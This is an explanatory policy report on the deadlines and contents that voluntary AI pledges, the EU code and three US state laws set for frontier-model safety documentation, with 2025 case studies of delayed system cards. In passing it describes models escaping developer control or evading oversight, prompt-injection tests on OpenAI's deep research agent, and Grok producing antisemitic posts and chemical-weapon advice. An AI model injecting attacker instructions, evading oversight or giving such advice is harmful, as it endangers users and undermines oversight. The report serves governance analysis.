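# When AI developers must publish safety documentation: the rules in voluntary pledges, codes of practice and statutes

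## What safety documents are and which rules require them

AI safety documentation is a developer's written account of a model's dangers: what the model can do, which harms the developer tested for, what the tests found, and what the developer did about the results. Makers of the most capable models started publishing such accounts by choice. Governments then asked for them, first through voluntary pledges and later through law. California, New York and Illinois have enacted statutes on the most powerful models. The European Union covers such models through its AI Act and an attached code of practice. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study by the think tank AEI, examines the state statutes.

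California's legislature gave its reasons for Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in the statute's opening findings. The text is available as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online database of AI laws. The legislature credited the major developers with making published safety plans an industry practice, but found that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. It wanted the government and the public to have "timely and accurate information".

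### The documents and who reads them

A system card, which some developers call a model card, is a public document that describes one model. Its readers include customers, journalists, outside researchers and rival companies. The three state laws require a public report of this kind, which they call a transparency report. Developers can publish a system card instead if it contains the required information.

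Much of that information is product data. SB 53 requires every developer of a frontier model to give its website, a means of contact, the model's release date, supported languages, output types and intended uses, and any general restrictions on the model's use. The report doesn't have to contain safety findings unless the company is a large frontier developer, meaning that its revenue with affiliates topped $500 million in the previous year. Large frontier developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under their own safety rules.

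"Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

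Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes a safety framework as a company-wide plan for identifying, assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. In the framework, a developer explains how it decides that a model has become dangerous and which safeguards then apply. The developer also explains how it protects unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. The framework is also public, and it is most useful when read with a system card, which reports what happened when the developer applied the framework's rules to a particular model.

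Other documents go only to regulators. In the EU, companies that sign the Safety and Security chapter of the code of practice give a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. California, New York and Illinois require only summaries, which large frontier developers must send for any assessment of catastrophic risk from *internal* use (the company's own use of its models). In California, the summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* names an office inside the Department of Financial Services, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* names the state's emergency management agency. All three states exempt these summaries from their public-records laws, so officials may know about the risks of a model that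 the public has not yet heard of.

Illinois also requires a report by an independent auditor on whether the developer has complied with the law. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report. In all three states, developers may also redact the other public documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. A developer that redacts a document must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

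### The stages of a release

A model is usually released in several stages, with more people able to use it at each one. During training only the developer has access, but the state laws already count a company as a frontier developer once it has started training a frontier model. Next comes internal use, often while training or testing continues, when employees use the model for code, research or company business. The model can do harm at this stage even though nobody outside the company has access, so the state laws require a framework to address internal use, including the possibility that a model gets around the company's oversight.

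The model then goes to outside testers, which include specialist firms and government bodies. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison that covers the period up to June 2026, reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate models before their public release.

In a limited preview, selected customers use the model for real work. Anthropic gave its Mythos model a restricted release of this kind in April 2026. Mythos could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems by itself. According to CSIS, the White House responded by briefly exploring government review of the most capable models before deployment. In June, the White House settled for a voluntary scheme.

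Paid access opens the model to anyone who subscribes or pays by usage, and lets other companies build products on it. General availability opens it to the public. The developer may then update the model by training it further or replacing it with a new version under nearly the same name, so the model people use in the autumn may differ from the one the system card described in the spring.

Few models go through every stage in this order. A developer can start paid access and general availability on the same day, or keep a model in preview for months. Each rule therefore has to specify the stage at which a document is due, and that stage is not the same in every rule.

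### Why the date matters, and how to measure it

In a hypothetical case, a developer opens paid access to a new model on 1 March. A hospital must decide that day whether to let the model read and edit the software behind its patient records, and it agrees, relying on the launch announcement. The system card, published on 22 March, shows that in tests the model sometimes obeyed instructions that an attacker had hidden in the files it was reading. The hospital can still withdraw the model's access, but it made its decision without information it needed, and the model has already been working in its systems for three weeks.

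*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which the state's governor requested, argues that transparency gives consumers, the public and future policymakers better information for their decisions. A legislator drafting next year's bill can use a safety document almost as well if it comes out three weeks late. But the delay harms early users and any official who has to judge the model while its use is spreading.

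The timing gap is the number of days between outside users first getting a model and the publication of its safety report. In the hospital's case it is 21 days. It is zero when both happen on the same day, and it keeps growing until a report appears. Giving the model to testers mainly for evaluation does not start the count, and the state laws make the same distinction when they define "deploy".

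The timing gap can vary greatly depending on which stage of release it is counted from. Suppose that selected customers get a model on 1 March, and that the public gets both the model and its system card on 29 March. The gap is 28 days if counted from the first customers' access, but zero if counted from general availability. A claim that a report was "on time" is therefore incomplete without the release stage used as the starting point.

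### Late, incomplete, or contrary to the framework

Complaints about safety reports tend to run together three failures that call for different evidence.

A report is late if the developer publishes it after the rule required it. Checking this requires identifying the event that made the report due, then comparing the due date with the publication date.

An incomplete report omits something that the rule requires. If a large frontier developer says it assessed the risk of biological weapons but leaves out the result, its report is incomplete under all three state laws, even if it is 200 pages long and was published on launch day. A report can be short without violating the laws, which require only summaries. Developers may also redact passages if they have a permitted reason and explain the redaction.

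The remaining failure is in the developer's conduct, and the report only reveals it. Suppose a company's framework promises that outside experts will test whether each new model can help with biological weapons before it is deployed. The company publishes its next system card on time, includes every required item, and reports that no outside evaluator took part. The card has no faults, and because it is honest, readers can tell that the company broke its own framework.

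New York's statute separates these, at least in part. Under the text from the New York State Senate, a large frontier developer can face a civil penalty for failing to publish "a compliant document" and, separately, for failing to comply with its own framework. Lateness and incompleteness both seem to fall under the first ground. The statute also lists materially false or misleading statements as a violation, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable. That provision would apply to the company in the example if it had claimed an outside test that never took place.

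Until a report is published, nobody outside the company can check whether it is complete or compare it with the framework. But publishing a report promptly is not evidence that it is good.

### Training compute and the two thresholds

Lawmakers settled mainly on training compute to single out the most capable models. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform in training a model. It doesn't measure speed, so a slower cluster of chips can reach the same total by running for longer.

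A common rule of thumb for estimating training compute is to multiply six operations by the number of parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words in the training text). A model with 400 billion parameters that uses all of them on each of 15 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations, as Brookings notes, and the three American states use 10^26, ten times as many. The model in the example is above the EU threshold but below the states' threshold. The state laws also count the operations used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification by the developer, so a further 7 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning would bring the total to 1.06 × 10^26 and make it a frontier model under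 those laws.

Compute is a convenient measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, but it is crude because a better training method can produce a more dangerous model with fewer operations. Brookings reports that critics also worry companies will keep their models just below the threshold. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and advise governments to keep revising them. California partly follows this advice by requiring its Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to change the definitions. The EU can designate a model as posing systemic risk (the AI Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable models) even if it falls below the threshold. CSIS concludes that the EU's rules cover more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any of the state laws.

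### The instruments in December 2026

California's is the only one of the three state laws in effect. It took effect in January 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The state has already opened registration for large developers, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*. The Illinois law will take effect in two stages, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

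Voluntary pledges continue alongside the statutes. The Seoul commitments, which 20 companies signed in 2024, centre on safety frameworks. Six companies signed the newest pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

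| Instrument | Date | Binding or voluntary | Whom it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024 | Voluntary | The 20 AI companies that signed | A pledge without legal force |
| EU AI Act | Enacted June 2024 | Binding | Providers of general-purpose AI models, with extra duties where a model poses systemic risk | In force since August 2024 |
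| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | July 2025 | Voluntary, as a way to show compliance with the AI Act | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Operates alongside the AI Act |
| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | Binding | Frontier developers, with extra duties for large ones | In effect since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026 | Binding | Frontier developers with models developed, deployed or operating in the state, with extra duties for large ones | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
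| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Signed July 2026 | Binding | Frontier developers, with extra duties for large ones | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027, framework and audit duties a year later |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | September 2026 | Voluntary | The six AI companies that signed | Signed; no legal force |

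## What the voluntary pledges promise, and when

On 21 July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight promises to the Biden administration about their AI models. The sixth was to publish a report on each important new model. Two later pledges, the G7's Hiroshima code of October 2023 and the Seoul commitments of May 2024, reuse its wording, sometimes verbatim. None of the three texts sets a deadline for these reports, and the only deadline in any of them is for the safety framework.

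### The promise to report on each new model

*Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023) commits the companies to publish "reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should cover the safety evaluations the company ran, the weaknesses that bear on where people should use the model, and the model's effects on societal risks such as fairness and bias. It should also give the results of any adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, that the company used to judge whether the model was fit to deploy. The first commitment, on testing, adds the company's safety procedures to this list. The one exception is for evaluations of dangerous capabilities, which a company need publish only as far as it judges responsible.

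The sixth commitment sets no deadline for the report, whether by date, interval or stage of release. The closest thing to one is in the preamble, which describes a duty to make sure that products are safe before the public gets them. The next sentence explains that this includes making the results of risk assessments public. Read together, the two sentences put publication before launch, but they are part of a statement of principles, and the sixth commitment does not repeat the word "before".

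The companies also acknowledged that users should understand the known capabilities and limitations of the systems they use, and a report published after release comes too late for the earliest users. It is fair to infer from this purpose that signatories ought to publish by release, but a company that published a month late could still say it had kept the letter of its promise.

As written, the reporting promise applies only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text gives GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a post for the research group GovAI, Ee and O'Brien identified this explicit focus on frontier models as notable.

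The promise's scope depends on what "current" means. If it means July 2023, the promise covers almost every flagship model released since then, and by now many small, cheap ones too. If it means the frontier on the day of each release, the promise covers only models that beat every rival, and a company that always came second would never have to publish a report. The named examples favour the first reading. "Overall" is also unclear, because the text doesn't say how to measure power. A model that beats GPT-4 at programming but loses to it at translation might or might not be covered. The state laws avoid this problem by using the number of training operations instead.

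The companies intended their promises to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force, and it is unclear whether that has happened. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. If one state's law is enough, the promise to report on catastrophic risks may already have lapsed, but if only a federal law counts, the whole reporting promise still applies. The part on fairness and bias is more likely to remain in effect either way, since SB 53's reports cover catastrophic risk and basic product information.

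Three months after the White House announcement, the G7 governments made a similar request of every organisation that builds advanced AI. Action 3 of the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* calls for transparency reports with "meaningful information for all new significant releases of advanced AI systems". Its list of what the reports should contain resembles the American one and adds risks to human rights and threats to privacy. But "for example" precedes the list, so a developer could leave out an item and still claim to follow the code.

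The G7 text is weaker than the American one in other ways. It is guidance, written mostly with "should", and organisations can choose whether to endorse it. Those that do should follow it in a manner "commensurate to the risks", so a developer that thinks its system is fairly safe can do less. But the code goes further than the American text in asking developers to keep their reports up to date and to write them clearly enough for users and for the businesses that deploy the system. It sets no deadline for the first report and no schedule for updates. It does imply that red-teaming (adversarial testing) must happen before release, because the report should include the tests the developer used to judge whether the system was fit to leave the development stage.

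The Hiroshima code later gained a reporting date, but it was not tied to the release of models. The G7 had promised to propose ways of monitoring whether organisations followed the code, and in February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental body that works on economic policy, launched a reporting scheme. It invited the first reports by 15 April 2025 and later ones on a rolling basis, and welcomed annual updates, according to an OECD statement republished by IEU Monitoring (2025). The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Organisations use these reports to describe how they manage risk, so a developer could submit one and release a new model the next day without publishing anything about that model's tests.

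### Seoul: one deadline, for the framework

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), had added more names by February 2025, bringing the total to 20. The signatories agreed to publish a safety framework on severe risks by the next AI summit, which France hosted in Paris in February 2025, almost nine months after the original sixteen signed.

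AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which gives the full text, sets out in some detail what the framework must contain. A company must set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced, and explain how it chose them. It must also describe the safeguards that will keep risks below the thresholds and the steps it will take if a model reaches one. In the extreme, it promises not to develop or deploy the model at all.

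This deadline was easy to check, because the summit had a public date and anyone could see whether a company had a framework on its website by then. The text set no later deadlines, including for reports on models released after the summit.

The seventh commitment is the one that could apply to individual models. Under it, companies promise "public transparency" on how they implement the first six. The first is to assess the risks of frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training, so the public should arguably learn what each assessment found. Belfield (2025) examines what these two commitments together mean in practice in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*. The assessment must come before deployment, but the commitments set no deadline for transparency about it.

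It also has two exceptions. A company may withhold information that would increase risk if published, such as the exact prompts that got a model to help with a pathogen. It may also withhold sensitive commercial information if publication would reveal it "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The wording leaves unclear whether this balancing test also applies to the first exception. If it does not, a company may withhold anything that would increase risk even slightly. The company decides whether either exception applies, and the text assigns nobody to review its decision. The company should still share the fuller details with "trusted actors", including its home government, but only "as appropriate" and with no deadline.

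The Seoul signatories also affirmed a list of current best practices. One is to report publicly on capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses, which repeats the heading of the White House's sixth commitment almost exactly. This extended a version of the American promise to companies such as Mistral AI in France, Naver in South Korea and Zhipu.ai in China. The Seoul list omits the White House commitment's sentence about a report for every significant release.

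The Seoul commitments are slightly wider in scope than the White House's 2023 promise. They cover general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones, so they include a model that only equals the best, which the 2023 promise does not. The Seoul threshold clearly moves as models improve, so a model that was in scope at its release may fall out of scope a year later, when better ones have overtaken it.

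### "Significant", "public" and "release"

The American pledge to publish depends on the words "significant", "public" and "releases", none of which it defines. The Hiroshima code also uses "significant" and "releases". Seoul's transparency clause uses only "public", which describes the transparency rather than the release, and its uncertainty lies in other terms. A developer who wants to publish little and a critic who wants to see a lot can each find a reading of any of these pledges that supports their position.

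| Pledge | Undefined term | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | "significant" | A new flagship generation | Any new model in scope that is more than a minor fix |
| White House, 2023 | "public" | Open to anyone who signs up | Open to any outside customer, including those in an invited preview |
| White House, 2023 | "releases" | The launch of a finished version | First use by outsiders, even under a label such as "experimental" |
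| Hiroshima code | "significant" | A new flagship generation | Any new version that changes the system's risks |
| Hiroshima code | "releases", without "public" | Launches to the general public | Also systems sold only to businesses or governments |
| Seoul commitments | "public transparency" | A general account of the company's procedures | The results of each model's risk assessment |
| Seoul commitments | "deploying" | General availability | Any use for real work, including inside the company |

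Suppose a developer opens a new model to paying customers on 3 June as an "experimental preview", then on 5 August drops the label, makes the model available to everyone and publishes a system card. The card appears on the day of release if "release" means general availability, but 63 days after it if "release" includes the paid preview. Both readings fit the 2023 text, and the difference matters in practice because some reports in 2025 appeared weeks after customers had the model.

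The broad readings are closer to the purpose of the pledges, because people rely on a preview as soon as they have it, and the label does not change what the model can do. One reason to resist the broadest readings is that if "significant" covered every small revision, a developer that updates a model each week would have to publish a report each week, and would probably write very short ones.

The three words determine whether a company owes a report, but not when the report is due. Even if everyone agreed on their definitions, critics would still have no date to hold the company to.

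### The 2026 arrangements: access and audits

The second Trump administration has made two voluntary arrangements with developers, and neither appears to require a report to the public on any model.

The first is an executive order of 2 June 2026, summarised in Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). Under it, developers can voluntarily give the federal government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities up to 30 days before release. A group of agencies led by the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, had 60 days to develop a classified test of those capabilities and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director, rather than a civilian regulator, makes the final decision on each model, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026).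 The voluntary framework for developers was due by 1 August, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026).

Accounts of the order differ on which release the 30 days precede. Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) says they come before the developer releases the model "more broadly", and NTD's *Trump Signs AI ‘Cyber Defense’ Executive Order* (2026) says they come before full public release. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) says they come before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", who get early access to protect critical infrastructure. BGR's version is more convincing because its analysis compares the signed text with a draft from May.

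The two accounts can put the start of government access on very different dates. If trusted partners receive a model on 1 July and the public on 1 August, the government could have it from 1 June on BGR's account, but only from 2 July on the other. BGR reports that the May draft allowed up to 90 days, and that some in the industry had pushed for 14 days.

Whichever date is right, the access is for the government. NTD quotes terms in the order that make this access subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements. The test for which models qualify is also secret, which Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts with the EU's published criteria. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the framework itself stayed private after the major developers met officials at the White House in early August,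 which displeased smaller labs. On 9 September a coalition of advocates asked the president to publish it, in a letter posted by ARI (2026), an AI policy campaign group. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell which models the government has examined, let alone what it found.

The second arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI in general. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the accord, but Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed both the 2023 and the Seoul pledges, did not.

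Mascellino describes four layers of control in the Accord's two pages. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and the chance that a model breaks into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and so should an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company fixes the problems they find. The reports that the Accord provides for therefore go to the company's directors.

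The Accord had no dates in September. The companies agreed to some on 3 December, at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them from the White House statement. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a first board committee meeting on compliance.

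The roadmap is the closest the Accord comes to a duty to publish. Companies are to "announce" their process for putting the controls in place, according to the Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, and this most naturally means a public announcement. But a roadmap is a plan for the company's controls, and it could omit all test results for the models on sale. The deadline for hiring an auditor doesn't bring a report much closer either because, as Stan notes, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company that signed a contract with an auditor on 31 December would be on schedule even if no audit was expected soon.

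In October the task force also told developers to report rogue behaviour by their models, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. These reports come after something has gone wrong, whereas a system card should tell users about a danger before they run into it.

Mascellino reports that President Trump called the Accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, similarly summed up the Accord in three terms: press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves."

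### Is loose wording worth it?

The first argument for loose wording is speed. In 2023 the companies made their promises immediately, about two and a half years before California's law took effect. For most of that time no binding American rule required a safety report on a frontier model, and a vague promise was better than none. The White House called the commitments only a first step towards binding obligations. Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS similarly called them a valuable first step that had to lead to regulation, in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (CNAS, 2023).

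Loose wording also makes a pledge easier to sign. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* emphasised that the Seoul companies came from the United States, China, Europe and the Middle East. No single legislature governs them all, and definitions that suited a cloud company in Seattle might not have suited a state-backed institute in Abu Dhabi. The science was changing too, and a strict list of tests written in May 2024 would look dated by now. The Seoul text lets companies change their approach as long as they explain the change publicly.

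Critics reply that a promise this loose is hard to break and so gives little assurance. PBS News' *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* noted when the 2023 commitments came out that they did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said of the June 2026 order that the companies "cannot be trusted to do the right thing voluntarily", in a statement quoted in California Insider's *Trump signs order seeking voluntary review of top AI models*.

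Critics have some evidence from another pledge. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before deployment. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. When Computer Weekly asked whether voluntary commitments were enough, the British government replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" and were a historic first. This is a small sample and concerns testing rather than publication, but it suggests that a promise can go unfulfilled for months without anyone being clearly in breach.

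Attracting many signatories is a good reason to leave a report's contents open, but a much weaker reason to leave its date open. Sixteen companies on several continents accepted a fixed deadline for their frameworks in the same document that left model reports undated, so a deadline does not by itself drive signatories away. The Accord also supports this, since its six companies signed without dates and accepted five dates about two months later.

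A deadline for model reports would have been harder on the companies than the deadline for frameworks. A framework needs one large effort, and the summit date did not interfere with anyone's product launch. If a report were due at every release, a company whose tests were running late would have to either hold the model back while a rival shipped or publish an unfinished document. That is a real objection to a strict rule, but the pledges could have set a looser one by allowing 30 days' grace, or by letting a company launch on time if it listed the tests it had not yet finished. None of the three texts contains either provision.

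## How developers used the pledges' loose wording in 2025

Between February and July 2025, OpenAI, Google and xAI gave outside users access to four new models before publishing a safety document on any of them. The companies published system cards for three of the models 22 to 42 days later. OpenAI said it had no plan to write one for the fourth, GPT-4.1. OpenAI and Google publicly defended some of these decisions with arguments that depend on words the pledges leave undefined.

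| Model | First outside access | First safety document | Timing gap | Developer's stated reason | Wording at issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research | 2 February 2025, Pro subscribers | System card, 25 February | 23 days | None for the delay; OpenAI described extra testing before wider access | "public", and "model" as against product |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Model card, 16 April | 22 days | An "experimental" release | "releases" |
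| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025, developers | Some test results on a web page, 14 May; no system card | 30 days to the results | "Not a frontier model" | "frontier" |
| xAI Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Model card dated 20 August | 42 days | Apparently none | "public transparency", which has no date |

### Deep research: subscribers before the card

Deep research is an agent inside ChatGPT that searches the web for some minutes and then writes up what it found. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), dated 2 February, offered it to subscribers on the Pro plan that day, with the Plus and Team plans to follow. Willison (2025), in *Deep research System Card*, recorded the rollout to Plus on 25 February, the day OpenAI published the card. Pro cost $200 a month and Plus $20. The gap is 23 days if counted from the Pro launch and zero if counted from the Plus launch. (TIME puts it at 22 days, one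 short of the count from OpenAI's own dates.)

OpenAI seems never to have said why it didn't publish the card at launch. The order of work in its *Deep Research System Card* (2025) may explain the delay. The company ran safety tests and governance reviews before the Pro launch, then did more human probing and automated testing before it widened access. A card published on 2 February would have lacked the later results.

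That is a decent reason to release a model in stages, but a weaker one for leaving the first customers without a document, because OpenAI could have published what it had and added the rest on 25 February. The White House pledge covers "public" releases, and anyone willing to pay $200 could buy deep research.

Some of the card's contents would have mattered to those buyers. Deep research reads pages that strangers wrote, so an attacker can plant instructions in a page for the model to obey, which is known as prompt injection. In one of OpenAI's tests with images, the attacker tried to make the model put a random location in its answer. The attack worked in 5 of 27 attempts (18.5%) before OpenAI added protections and in 1 of 38 (2.6%) afterwards. These samples are small, and OpenAI expected some real attacks to be more advanced than its tests. The card's summary does not make clear which protections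 the first subscribers had.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have argued that deep research was a product and therefore fell outside the White House pledge, which is about models. That argument would have been weak. In the card, OpenAI calls it "the deep research model", describes training it on new browsing data, and says it runs on an early version of o3, a model the company did not release until April. The pledge also asks for public reports on "model or system capabilities", as quoted in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), and a product built around a model is a system.

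### Gemini 2.5 Pro: an "experimental" release

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and claimed that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". The announcement did not mention safety, according to *Google breaks its promises* in the newsletter Transformer. A week later, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that model cards were "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*).

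Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, explained why the model had no model card yet in a TechCrunch interview on 3 April, which TIME summarises. Doshi called the model an "experimental" release and said that Google gives such models a limited release, improves them using feedback, and publishes a model card at the production launch.

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 16 April, 22 days after the model's release, and at first had only a brief section on safety tests. Readers had to wait until 28 April, 34 days after the release, for information about dangerous capabilities. Google then updated the card with a 17-page document that gave results for specific evaluations, and concluded that the model had made "significant" though not yet dangerous gains in areas including hacking. Google had always planned to publish a fuller technical report on the whole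 2.5 family once those models were generally available, and the report seems to have appeared in late June, according to Nolan's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (2025).

Doshi's reason works only if an experimental release does not count as a "release" under the pledge, and none of the pledges makes that exception. This release is also hard to call limited. TIME notes that days before the interview, Google had rolled the model out to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions, and had posted that it wanted the model in "more people's hands asap". Nor could Google argue that the model was not "frontier", since it was advertising the model as better than its rivals.

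Google can reasonably defend the delay. A card for a model that changes every few weeks soon goes out of date. The company also published the card while the model was still labelled a "preview", which was earlier than Doshi's rule required. And if the tests came before the release, as Google maintains, it kept the Seoul promise to assess risks before deployment. But in that case, Google already had results on 25 March that it could have published, which makes the delay harder to excuse.

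Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, doubted that Google had finished its safety tests. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) gives two explanations he considered: Google might have released the model before completing the tests, or it might have adopted a policy of withholding results until a model reached all users. Doshi's account fits the second explanation better, though nobody outside Google could check. Google told Kahn and Nolan that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate".

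### GPT-4.1: "not a frontier model"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on 14 April 2025, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches new GPT-4.1 series of language models for developers* (2025) reported. The company published no system card and told journalists it would not publish one because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". According to Kahn and Nolan, OpenAI reasoned that its o3 and o4-mini models, which reason at length before answering, beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks.

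The timing complicates the comparison, because OpenAI didn't release o3 and o4-mini until 16 April, and no customer could use either on the day GPT-4.1 came out. Two older reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini, were already available, but the comparison with them gives mixed results. The scores below come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*.

| Test | GPT-4.1 | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
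| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 54.6% | 41.0% | 49.3% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 48.1% | 74.3% | 87.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 66.3% | 75.7% | 77.2% |

GPT-4.1 was OpenAI's best released model at one kind of programming work but was well behind the company's best at mathematics and science. Whether the White House pledge covered it depends on the word "overall", which the pledge does not define.

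Whether the pledge covered GPT-4.1 also depends on which version applies, because the White House changed the definition of a covered model. The version that OpenAI signed in July 2023 refers to the whole industry's frontier. Wang and colleagues point out that when eight more companies joined in September 2023, the White House instead compared each new model with the most advanced one "produced by the company making the commitment". OpenAI's reason fits the September wording fairly well, since the company had stronger reasoning models. It fits the July wording only if the frontier advances as newer models are released. GPT-4.1 is almost certainly covered if the frontier is fixed at the models named in 2023, which include GPT-4, because OpenAI says GPT-4.1 outperforms GPT-4o, a later model than GPT-4, "across the board".

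The lack of a system card for GPT-4.1 is also hard to justify under the other pledges. Under the G7 code, companies should report on every "significant" release. OpenAI announced GPT-4.1 with "major improvements" in coding and planned to shut down its larger GPT-4.5 Preview three months later. Software developers who had built on GPT-4.5 would have had to switch models, and OpenAI proposed GPT-4.1 as the replacement.

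OpenAI did report on the models it considered most capable, and it had published a safety report on o3 and o4-mini by the day after their release. It is sensible for a company with limited staff for testing and writing to put its strongest model first. But overall capability is a poor guide to a particular danger, and a model that trails in mathematics could still be the best available at finding flaws in software. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o had found some risks, all below its limit for release. Kahn and Nolan observe that, without a report, nobody outside the company could tell whether the more capable GPT-4.1 had crossed that limit.

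On 14 May, 30 days after launching GPT-4.1, OpenAI opened a web page of safety results that included the model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*. OpenAI described the contents as "a subset" of its evaluations. The page falls short of the report in the White House pledge, which should also cover the model's limitations and effects on society, among other things.

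### Grok 4: the longest wait and the thinnest promise

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, according to *Grok 4*, an entry in Microsoft's catalogue of models for business customers. The day before, xAI's chatbot had produced antisemitic posts and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI did not mention the posts at its hour-long launch event, Axios reported in *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). Eight days after the launch, xAI had still not published a system card, according to Nolan (2025) in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. In remarks quoted in Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*, Boaz Barak, a researcher at the rival OpenAI, complained that xAI had published no information on any safety or dangerous-capability tests, and said that Grok gave advice on chemical weapons and suicide methods.

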